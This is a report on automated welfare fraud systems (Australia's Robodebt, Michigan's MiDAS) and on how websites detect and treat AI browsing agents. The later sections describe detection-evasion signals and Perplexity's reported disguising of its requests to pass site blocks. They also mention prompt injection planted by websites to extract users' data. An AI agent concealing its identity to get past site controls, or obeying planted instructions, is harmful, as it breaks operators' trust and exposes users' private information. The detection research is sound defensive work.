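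Income averaging spreads the $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or $1,000 in each, so all 13 of her nil reports look false.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Someone earning $1,000 would receive only $50, so the software calculates that the woman was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for $5,850 plus a 10% penalty, a total of $6,435, although she owes nothing.

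Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Another claimant draws the same benefit all year and earns $200 in every second fortnight without reporting it. Her benefit should have been $50 lower in each of those 13 fortnights, so she was overpaid $650. Her averaged income is only $100 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt. An average is reliable only if the person's pay was the same in every fortnight it covers.

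Australian law tests income each fortnight so that people get help when they have little money. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness on Robodebt, wrote on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who finishes a degree in November and starts work in December receives several months of student benefit and several months of full pay in the same tax year.

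Glenn (2017), who investigated the system as Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, gives another example in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. A student may work for the same shop for two weeks each holiday, but the employer may report one continuous job from the first day to the last.

### From 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

Centrelink, the benefits service of Australia's Department of Human Services, had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked riskiest. A compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Staff could use averaging only after trying every other means. The department warned in its guidelines that averaging would give the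 wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of a year.

In 2015 the government decided to pursue all the discrepancies, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. It expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt and depended on keeping staff out of the process.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains why the forecast was doubtful. The government assumed that hundreds of thousands of uninvestigated discrepancies were uncollected debts. But a discrepancy may have an innocent cause, and the 20,000 files that staff were already checking each year had probably yielded most of the money.

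The fully automated version started in September 2016 and soon sent 20,000 notifications a week. The software sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address and gave her 21 days to "confirm" her income online. If she didn't respond to the letter or a reminder, the software averaged her pay over the period the employer had declared, calculated a debt and sent her a bill, usually with a 10% "recovery fee". The department could then deduct the money from her current benefit, take her tax refund or hand the debt to collectors.

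The department had no good reason to expect most people to reply. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of the people it wrote to got in touch, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. At those rates, the software would use unchecked tax data for about 80% of people (the 60% who didn't reply and the 20% who accepted the figures). In January 2017 the department counted 99,404 people with debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the automated system.

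Some of those people had done what the letter asked. They confirmed their employer and their total for the year, both of which were correct, and got a debt. Nobody had warned them that confirming the total allowed the software to average it. Staff had also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online.

### One employer under two names

The Royal Commission also confirmed that the software sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match employers' names. Glenn gives the example of someone who had declared wages from "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's. If the software didn't match the two names, $400 of declared pay and $400 of reported pay would become $800 of income.

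The department had rules for ignoring small differences in company names, such as a missing "Pty Ltd", but no such rule will catch every nickname or trading name. Under the old process, an officer could have looked up the business or phoned the recipient.

### Proving when a job ended

The department no longer asked employers for payroll records, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves. The letters could concern income from six years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits.

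Glenn describes a woman he calls Ms H, who left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. She told Centrelink at the time that the job had ended. Her employer's tax record showed her working there for the whole year to June 2011, and in 2016 the software billed her for $5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and her employment contract but could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times.

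A compliance officer then reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked for the entire year. The department also mistakenly told her in writing that she didn't need to do anything further. Eight days later, a debt collector demanded the full amount. When she asked Centrelink to contact the employer, a staff member told her that this was her responsibility. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

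Glenn lists five complainants, including Ms H, whose combined debts fell from $16,211 to $1,210 once the department had better information. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the average error was probably smaller. But these five had also succeeded in getting someone to review their debts.

### "The system had not changed"

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had explained the averaging problem to the minister. The government defended the scheme for nearly three more years.

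Robodebt used the same data matching as before, but it made averaging the normal method, when the department had always used it as a last resort. Ministers nevertheless claimed that the system had not changed.

About 20% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, and critics called this the error rate. Glenn rejected the term because these people had explained a discrepancy before any debt arose, and because the old manual checks had cleared a similar share. He was right that it was not the error rate for debts, but it also did not show that the other 80% had correct debts. Most of those debts were based on income that nobody had checked. Glenn found that the department had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high.

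The Ombudsman's report concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Ministers used this as proof that Robodebt was lawful, although the Ombudsman had decided not to question its legality in the report. According to the Royal Commission, the department contributed heavily to the text, and officials gave the Ombudsman's office an untrue account of why earlier legal concerns no longer applied.

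Those concerns dated from 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law required using people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

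In 2017 one of the department's lawyers advised that it could use averaging as a last resort if a recipient had not replied, but cited no statute or court decision. A law firm reached the opposite conclusion in a 2018 draft, which the officials never had finalised. Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, kept cancelling debts because averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. The department corrected the debts of people who appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income.

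In 2019 Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which let it avoid a ruling on averaging, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. He concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt unless other evidence showed steady pay over exactly the period the employer had declared. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone. It also settled a second case, Deanna Amato's, in which the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt.

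### Refunds and a second settlement

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them. These figures come from Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid on averaged debts and to cancel the rest.

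Some of these people had been overpaid. The settlement has a category for recipients whose debts, recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had collected. The Royal Commission questioned how many overpayments were large enough to justify pursuing people years later, and nobody knows how many cost more to collect than they brought in.

The first class action settlement added about $112 million in compensation in 2021. The $1.2 billion in the headline of The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) also includes refunds and cancelled debts. The article reports that Justice Murphy thought the flaw in averaging should have been obvious, but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy.

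The Royal Commission then revealed thousands of internal documents, and two members of the class action applied to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or disregarded the likely harm. Justice Beach wrote in his judgment that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it had certainly become clear by 2017. The parties settled, so no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

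The judge approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It costs the government up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier payments: $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. A company that helped fund the litigation gets $35 million of the compensation. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the remaining compensation averages about $3,500 each.

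People who paid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750 without providing evidence. Those who had an averaged debt but paid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. People in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. The judge noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

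According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments after individual assessments should begin in mid-2028, almost nine years after the government abandoned averaging.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules behind them for independent experts to check, and give people a clear way to challenge the result. It also recommended generally pausing collection while someone disputes a debt. The usual argument for secrecy, that criminals could study the rules, is a weak reason to hide the averaging rule, because a recipient who had known it could have protected herself only by supplying better evidence of her pay.

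### What MiDAS compared

The recession that began in 2007 had left Michigan's unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion when it commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. MiDAS cost about $47 million and went into service in October 2013, around the time the agency laid off hundreds of people who had investigated fraud.

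MiDAS compared claimants' reports with what employers had reported about their pay and reasons for leaving. It searched new claims and old ones, some from 2007. The agency has never published the exact rules, but lawyers worked out several of them from their clients' cases.

One error was a form of income averaging. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the case of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off at the start of February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and claimed he had earned $723.62 in each week, including those when he was unemployed.

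If a worker and an employer disagreed about why a job had ended, the software also accepted the employer's account, according to the lawyer Anthony Paris. His client Carmelita Colvin had collected benefits after a cleaning company stopped giving her work. The company reported that she had quit, and in 2014 the agency accused her of fraud and demanded more than $13,000. At a hearing nearly six years later, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, and a judge dismissed the case. By then a sheriff's office had turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge and the debt.

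MiDAS also lacked some of the records it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, found evidence that some files were lost in the transfer from the agency's old computer. New documents could be missing too. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a scanning system that MiDAS could not read. He received a fraud finding, which a judge reversed. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had a problem importing data.

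### A questionnaire with ten days to answer

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. It then used a logic tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no tests, to decide whether the person had committed fraud. The software found fraud if the claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a federal appeals court ruling.

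Silence is poor evidence of intent to defraud, especially if the person did not know about the questionnaire. Most people looked at their benefits account only while receiving benefits, so the questions could sit unread for years. The agency then mailed its decision, often to an old address. After 30 days without an appeal, it began to take money from wages and tax refunds. In one month of 2014, the agency left unanswered about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls it received in business hours.

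Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. The agency wanted $22,000 in all and told him he had missed the deadline to appeal. A law school clinic eventually got the charge dismissed, and he recovered most of the money. By then he had gone bankrupt, moved into a friend's basement and skipped some of his diabetes treatment.

### Penalties of four times the benefit

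Robodebt's penalty was 10%, while Michigan's was 400%. Under Michigan's rule, a person accused of wrongly receiving $10,000 had to repay that sum plus $40,000, with interest. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, calls this by far the highest rate in the country. She is a law professor who represented some of the accused, and her case against the agency is partisan, but its basic arithmetic comes from state law at the time.

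A state fund that receives these penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. In December 2016 the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Wrong accusations therefore earned the state money, much as the Dutch savings target rewarded cancelled allowances, and the agency had less reason to look for mistakes. The fund's growth does not show that anyone designed MiDAS to accuse innocent people.

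### How Michigan answered its critics

The state auditor criticised MiDAS in February 2016. The agency replied that it generally agreed with the findings and had already started making changes, according to FOX 17's *state audit shows unemployment agencys computer failed* (2016). The agency had stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015.

That December, when the first review showed how many findings were wrong, the agency's spokesman Dave Murray said that trained staff now decided every case and that the agency would keep watching for fraud. When asked the next year whether data had gone missing, he called it "a very technical question" and promised an answer that never came. According to the agency's records, judges were already blaming MiDAS for false findings in spring 2014, so the agency could have stopped more than a year earlier.

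The company that built the system said it had worked as the state intended, and that officials asked for a halt only after newspapers made it a big enough issue. The defence is self-interested but plausible, since the agency wanted to automate as many decisions as possible. In court documents public by 2020, no one who built or approved the system had accepted responsibility.

Michigan's agency settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing not to use MiDAS for fraud decisions without human review and to re-examine the remaining cases. The legislature improved the notices and cut the penalty to 100%. The agency reported that it had reversed about two thirds of the findings and repaid $21 million.

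A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took almost nine years. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any deductions. Around 40,000 people had been accused, so most were not part of the settlement.

Law school lawyers told the state senate in 2020 that the agency was probably still pursuing close to 20,000 people. The reviews had left a similar number of findings in place, so part of the disagreement may be about whether those findings were sound. Kohl says the agency treats a decision as final if the person did not appeal within 30 days, even if they never received it.

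MiDAS also made errors that favoured the accused. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, reports that a later audit found the agency had set fraud penalties too low in 49.4% of cases and might have missed $840 million. The auditors blamed faulty programming. Michigan has hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace the system.

### What the two reviews found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined its fraud findings in two groups, those the software had made alone and those in which staff had some part. The Associated Press (2017) reported the results for the first group. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the second, about half of which the agency had reviewed by May 2017.

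| | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Reversed | 20,965 (93%) | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Upheld | 1,462 | 7,582 |

The 93% rate describes only the first group, though Kohl and many news reports apply it to every fraud finding that MiDAS produced. For both groups together, the rate was about two thirds.

A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was honest. In the second group, 72% of the reversals were due to averaged wages. The U.S. Department of Labor had ruled out averaging, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't cooperate. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. The 93% and the 47.5% are therefore rates of unsupported accusations, and the rates of false accusations are probably somewhat lower. But the agency may also have upheld some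 findings only because a claimant had moved and never gave her side.

### Did it help to involve staff?

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which suggests that they did some good. The gap does not show how much, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The software automatically found fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered, so the fully automated group probably contained many people who had never had a chance to respond. Staff may have seen more cases in which a claimant had replied or sent documents, and those cases would have had better evidence whoever decided them. The agency also did most of the two reviews in different years and may not have applied the same standard in both.

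In the second group, about 4,950 of the 14,454 findings, or roughly a third, were reversed because of averaging. Staff had been involved in all of these cases, and the averaged wages still led to a fraud finding. Only 13% of the group was reversed for other reasons. Staff could apparently catch some of the software's mistakes but usually accepted the wage figure it gave them, or had no better one.

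In Australia, compliance officers handled 100,000 Robodebt cases by hand from July 2015, before the automated system was ready. They were told not to ask employers for pay records, and they averaged the tax data if the recipient didn't reply. Ms H did send documents, but an officer still decided that she had worked for a whole year, which was the same mistake the software made.

After the outcry in early 2017, the department added human contact. It sent letters by registered post, tried to phone people who didn't answer, accepted bank statements and passed more disputed cases to staff. These changes must have spared some people a wrong debt. But the department still averaged income for anyone who did not provide fortnightly figures, which was still unlawful.

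Before 2015, the department's officers avoided most of these errors by obtaining the payroll records. American unemployment offices must also make an independent check of this kind. An official who only looks at the two mismatched records again cannot tell which explanation of the mismatch is true.

Appeal judges could find out by questioning both sides. The Associated Press reports that they upheld 8% of computer-made fraud findings, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency. People with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, as in California, but some of these cases were very easy to settle. MiDAS accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud over a job he had left in August 2013. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative confirmed that Kester had told the agency he had quit, and conceded that Kester had committed no fraud.

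## How websites and payment systems treat AI agents now

AI agents have begun to do some of what human helpers do. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the startup Instinct promise agents that will book a table, clear out an inbox or buy shoes, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). These agents often work inside the user's existing accounts, so the clicks in an account a shop recognizes may come from software.

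Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026, and people soon began using it to shop on Amazon, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome has 6 million users. It also reports 50 million paying customers for OpenAI and 2.4 million for the AI search company Perplexity, though many of them may never use an agent.

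Some agents run on the user's own computer. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet requests and displays Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Claude's extension and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser also run on the user's computer. Other agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus, use a browser on the provider's computers, so the shop receives their requests from there.

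### How websites recognise a machine

Bots, programs that use websites automatically, made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Some index pages for search engines, while others try stolen passwords or buy up tickets for resale. Websites therefore try to estimate whether a visitor is a person. Cloudflare, for example, gives each request a bot score that combines known device fingerprints, tests inside the browser and machine-learning models, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026).

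Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded every click, keystroke and scroll to find out what visits by AI agents look like in a site's data. They had seven agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum, with 1,000 trials per agent, and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. All seven agents completed every task, usually within three minutes.

| Sign | Person | Agent on the user's computer | Agent on the provider's computers |
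|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Home, work or mobile network | The user's own | The provider's |
| Device fingerprint | Differs from person to person | Usually that of the user's computer | The same for many users |
| Mouse | Moves continuously towards the target | Jumps to the target | Jumps to the target |
| Typing | Slow and irregular, often with overlapping keys | Pasted, filled in by program, or typed within milliseconds | Pasted, or typed within milliseconds |

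The device fingerprint reveals little about an agent running on the user's own machine. Claude, Atlas and an open-source agent called Browser Use produced the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac, because the fingerprint depended mostly on the Mac. Agents running on providers' computers had much more uniform fingerprints. Manus produced only five in 1,000 trials, one of which appeared in 97% of the trials, while the 56 students produced 57.

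The agents' behaviour identified them more reliably. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms. Claude normally changed a field's contents without pressing any keys, and when the researchers told it to type, it left less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes. None of the agents moved the pointer across the page.

A classifier that used only device fingerprints had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of cases found. A classifier that used only behaviour scored above 0.999, but its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task it had not seen in training. A classifier that used both kinds of evidence still scored at least 0.93 on a new task.

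These scores do not measure how often the classifier would mistake people who use websites in unusual ways for agents, since everyone in the human group was an undergraduate at one university. Someone who cannot use a mouse may fill in a form with the keyboard and leave no pointer path. Password managers fill in fields with code, as Claude does. The library volunteer pasted thirty names and addresses into the unemployment form, so her activity would show one of the same signs as that of three of the seven agents.

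### Human or bot?

A detector that classifies every visitor as either human or bot has no suitable category for an AI agent. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such classifiers on 5,000 sessions by people and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used automation program. The ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

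| Classifier | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

The last two classifiers combine many decision trees. XGBoost labelled every agent a bot, but the researchers attribute this to coincidences, such as the lack of scrolling, and consider the result brittle.

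Whether a label is wrong depends on what the website uses it for. If the purpose is to detect software, the simple neural network mislabelled 39.1% of the sessions. But if the purpose is to keep out abuse and let customers in, the other 60.9% would be the mistakes, because the website would turn away agents that were doing what their users had asked. The same detector would also label some thieves' agents as human and let them in. Its labels don't depend on whether anyone authorised the agent.

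The researchers next trained classifiers with a third label, "agent". In 30 training runs with three types of classifier, these identified every agent session in the test data. Two measurements were enough to find all the agents: how often the mouse reported a movement and how much its clicks varied in length. A person using a mouse makes many small movements and uneven clicks, while Playwright produces few or no such movements and nearly identical clicks. The classifier also detected all 524 further sessions in which the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people's mice.

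The study found a reliable sign of Playwright more than of AI. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that controls the mouse through the computer's operating system would probably escape detection. An ordinary script can also use Playwright, and the study simulated its bot sessions from assumed statistics instead of recording real bots. So we cannot tell how well the third label would separate a customer's agent from a criminal's script that drives the browser in the same way. The agent sessions also came from one model, and the human ones from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

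A classifier that used only one of the measurements, the straightness of the pointer's path, caught every agent because it labeled every visitor an agent. A third of the test sessions were agents, so its precision was 33%. A seller of detection software could make this classifier look perfect by reporting only the share of agents it caught.

Xu and Li propose a puzzle that works like a CAPTCHA in reverse. The website fills a long passage of text with randomly chosen facts and asks a question about it that a language model can answer but a simple script cannot. Eight language models answered correctly in 96.5% of 800 attempts and used an average of 1,647 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). This could keep out simple scripts that flood a website with junk, but it would not stop fraud, because a thief can also use a language model.

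### The agent that gave its name

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent their seven agents back to the website. Six completed all the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so the researchers concluded that Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. On these settings, an agent's provider would have done best by not identifying its agent, though Cloudflare's paid products may work better.

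Cloudflare and Perplexity had already argued over identification in August 2025. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of fetching pages from websites that had barred its crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, by making the requests look as if they came from an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that it fetched pages because a user had just asked a question, which made it the user's assistant and not a crawler. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

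Both companies had a commercial interest, since Cloudflare offers tools for blocking and charging AI bots and Perplexity needs other people's pages to answer questions. Perplexity's distinction is still real, because a person who asks about one page has a different purpose from a company that copies a million. But website operators cannot see the question that led to a request, and it is harder for them to believe a company's explanation when the company disguises its requests.

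### Amazon and Perplexity in court

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Amazon said this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that shopping with the assistant is the same as shopping with any browser, and compared the assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout.

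In March 2026, a federal district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. By early April, the order was on hold while Perplexity appealed (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)).

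On 4 August the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court cancelled the order. It reasoned that the law punishes a person who enters a computer without authorisation, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The state claim failed for the same reason.

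Amazon had argued that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide which comparison was better. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

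The ruling may not protect every agent. Rijo describes it as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent like ChatGPT Agent visits the shop's site from its provider's computers, so a shop could argue that the provider is the one accessing its site.

If the user is the one who enters a shop's computers, she may also be responsible for what the agent does there, just as American taxpayers are responsible for a return that someone else prepared. This is an inference, because the court was deciding only who had entered Amazon's computers.

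Amazon's case against Perplexity has gone back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

### Which shops let agents in

Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began to block Muse. Constantin reports that users saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" breached the Amazon Conditions of Use they had agreed to. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

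Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon compared Meta to a food delivery app and said such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history.

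The first two complaints are about security, and a bank would have similar concerns about a daughter who logs in with her father's password. The last is at least partly about business, since Amazon sells its own shopping assistant and earns money from ads on pages that agents skip. Zhang and Xu (2026) observe in *Delegation Rights* that automated use of accounts can weaken the signals that fraud detection relies on, and that banning it can both protect users and shut out competitors. An outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive contributed to Amazon's decision.

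Other sellers want the business that AI agents bring. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports the same split among other retailers.

Websites turn some AI agents away by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists three reasons a website may refuse an agent: security rules, mistaking it for a scraper (a program that copies content), and a deliberate decision to block it. A user whose agent fails will often not know which reason applied.

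### What a payment check would see

Agents can make a fraud check less accurate even if neither the check nor the criminals change. Suppose that scripts testing stolen card numbers attempt 10,000 purchases a month from an online shop, and that no honest customer uses automation. The shop blocks every automated purchase, and every purchase it blocks is fraudulent. Then customers start to use agents, which attempt 30,000 honest purchases a month. The same rule now blocks 40,000 purchases, of which only a quarter are fraudulent. Any shop that treats automation as proof of fraud will have this problem as agents spread.

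If the shop's detector mistook agents for people as often as SAINT did, it would let through 10,350 of the honest agent purchases and block the other 19,650. It would also let through about a third of the purchases by any thieves using the same kind of agent.

Bourla's card payment system keeps one record for all devices with the same details. Manus presented nearly the same device in almost every trial, so thousands of its users could share a record. In a system that counted only frauds, that record would eventually look like a very active fraud ring. If the system also counted honest purchases, the device would look mostly honest, and a thief using Manus would benefit from other users' good record.

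An AI agent running on a customer's laptop would match the device and location the bank expects at login, but it would type differently from the customer. An agent running on its provider's computers could differ on all three. If it then paid a new recipient, the bank would have the same reasons to be suspicious as when a thief or a caregiver takes over an account.

Payment companies that sell ways to verify agents benefit from the belief that banks wrongly decline many agents' purchases, so their warnings are weak evidence of how often this happens. A shop or bank could estimate the rate from its own records by counting the declined agent purchases that the same customer then completed by hand and never disputed. This would miss customers who gave up, and the shop or bank would need to be able to recognise agents.

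### Thirty claims by agent

Nearly all the evidence on how AI agents are treated comes from shops and test websites. Any claim about how a benefit office would treat them is an inference from that evidence and from how human helpers have fared.

If each of the thirty former factory workers had asked an agent on their own computer to file their unemployment claim, instead of coming to the library, the claims would have come from thirty devices and thirty internet addresses. There would have been no cluster around the library laptop. The agency might still have noticed quick, practised form-filling and pasted details, both on F5's list of warning signs. But it would have had to judge each claim separately, so one worker's fraud would not have cast suspicion on the others.

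If the agents ran on one provider's computers, the problem would be worse than it was at the library. The workers' claims would share device details with those of everyone else in the state who used the same agent. Suppose there were 5,000 such claims and 1% were fraudulent, the same rate as among other claims. A rule that flags every cluster of ten or more, like the one Wu and Chen used for an online shop, would flag 4,950 honest claims and 50 fraudulent ones.

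Groups of honest users are also harder to recognise when they all use the same agent. Cloudflare recognised shared internet addresses mainly by the variety of their traffic, but users of one cloud agent would have nearly identical devices and similar typing and scrolling. If the agent also wrote their answers to open questions, such as why a job had ended, the wording might be similar too. A rule that scores groups by their members' similarity would then treat ordinary use of the agent as evidence of a fraud ring.

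The agency could ignore the details that come from the agent and check those that come from the claimant, such as the work history and the bank account. U.S. Digital Response recommends this approach for shelters whose address many claimants use. But fraud rings could use the same agent for cover, and the agency would then depend on the remaining checks, such as whether many claims are paid into one account.

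Wang and colleagues note that a malicious website can plant instructions that trick an agent into revealing its user's private information. Criminals can deceive human caregivers too, but only one at a time, while a flaw in a popular agent is present in every copy. If thousands of customers who use the same agent suddenly began to pay the same new recipient, a bank would be right to stop the payments even though every customer was honest.

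Agents also have an advantage over human helpers, because their providers can keep a record of what the user asked for, which pages the agent saw and what it entered. The library volunteer had only a sign-up sheet, and Porfirio Mejia, the New York grocer whose tills printed only totals, lost his right to accept food stamps. A good record could show whether the claimant or the agent invented a child on a benefit form. But it would not prove that the person giving the instructions owned the account, and it would contain a lot of private information. The provider might also be reluctant to hand over a record that showed its own mistake.

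Shops have a reason to stop wrongly blocking AI agents, because a blocked agent may take its user's money to a competitor. A benefit office has no competitor, and it may save money when a claimant gives up. Shops are therefore likely to improve their treatment of agents sooner than benefit offices, where a wrong flag does more harm.

The companies that provide AI agents are also much larger than most helpers. Perplexity could afford to fight Amazon in a federal appeals court, while Mejia decided that a lawyer would cost too much. But Perplexity was defending access for its own product, and a provider has much less reason to take up the case of one user whose benefit claim an agency has frozen.

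## Ways for a helper or an AI agent to prove its authority

A bank or benefit agency has less need to guess from devices and typing speed if it knows who is acting, for which customer, and within what limits. People already have several ways to show this, and companies are now building similar ones for AI agents.

### How people show that they may act for someone

A power of attorney is a legal document in which one person gives another the right to act for them. It may cover everything the person owns or only one bank account. A bank that has accepted the document can give the helper her own login.

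Benefit agencies often have their own ways to authorize a helper. The US Social Security Administration, which pays old-age and disability benefits, appoints a "representative payee" to manage them and doesn't accept a power of attorney for this purpose. The payee receives the money, must spend it on the beneficiary's needs and must keep records. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions similarly chooses "appointees". Both agencies do this only for people who can't manage their own benefits, so the arrangement doesn't suit someone who can manage their benefits but has no computer.

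An American tax preparer puts their number on each return, so the IRS knows who prepared it and for whom. The client also signs a form approving the return, but the preparer keeps that form and the IRS sees it only on request. A dishonest preparer can therefore change the refund account after the client has signed.

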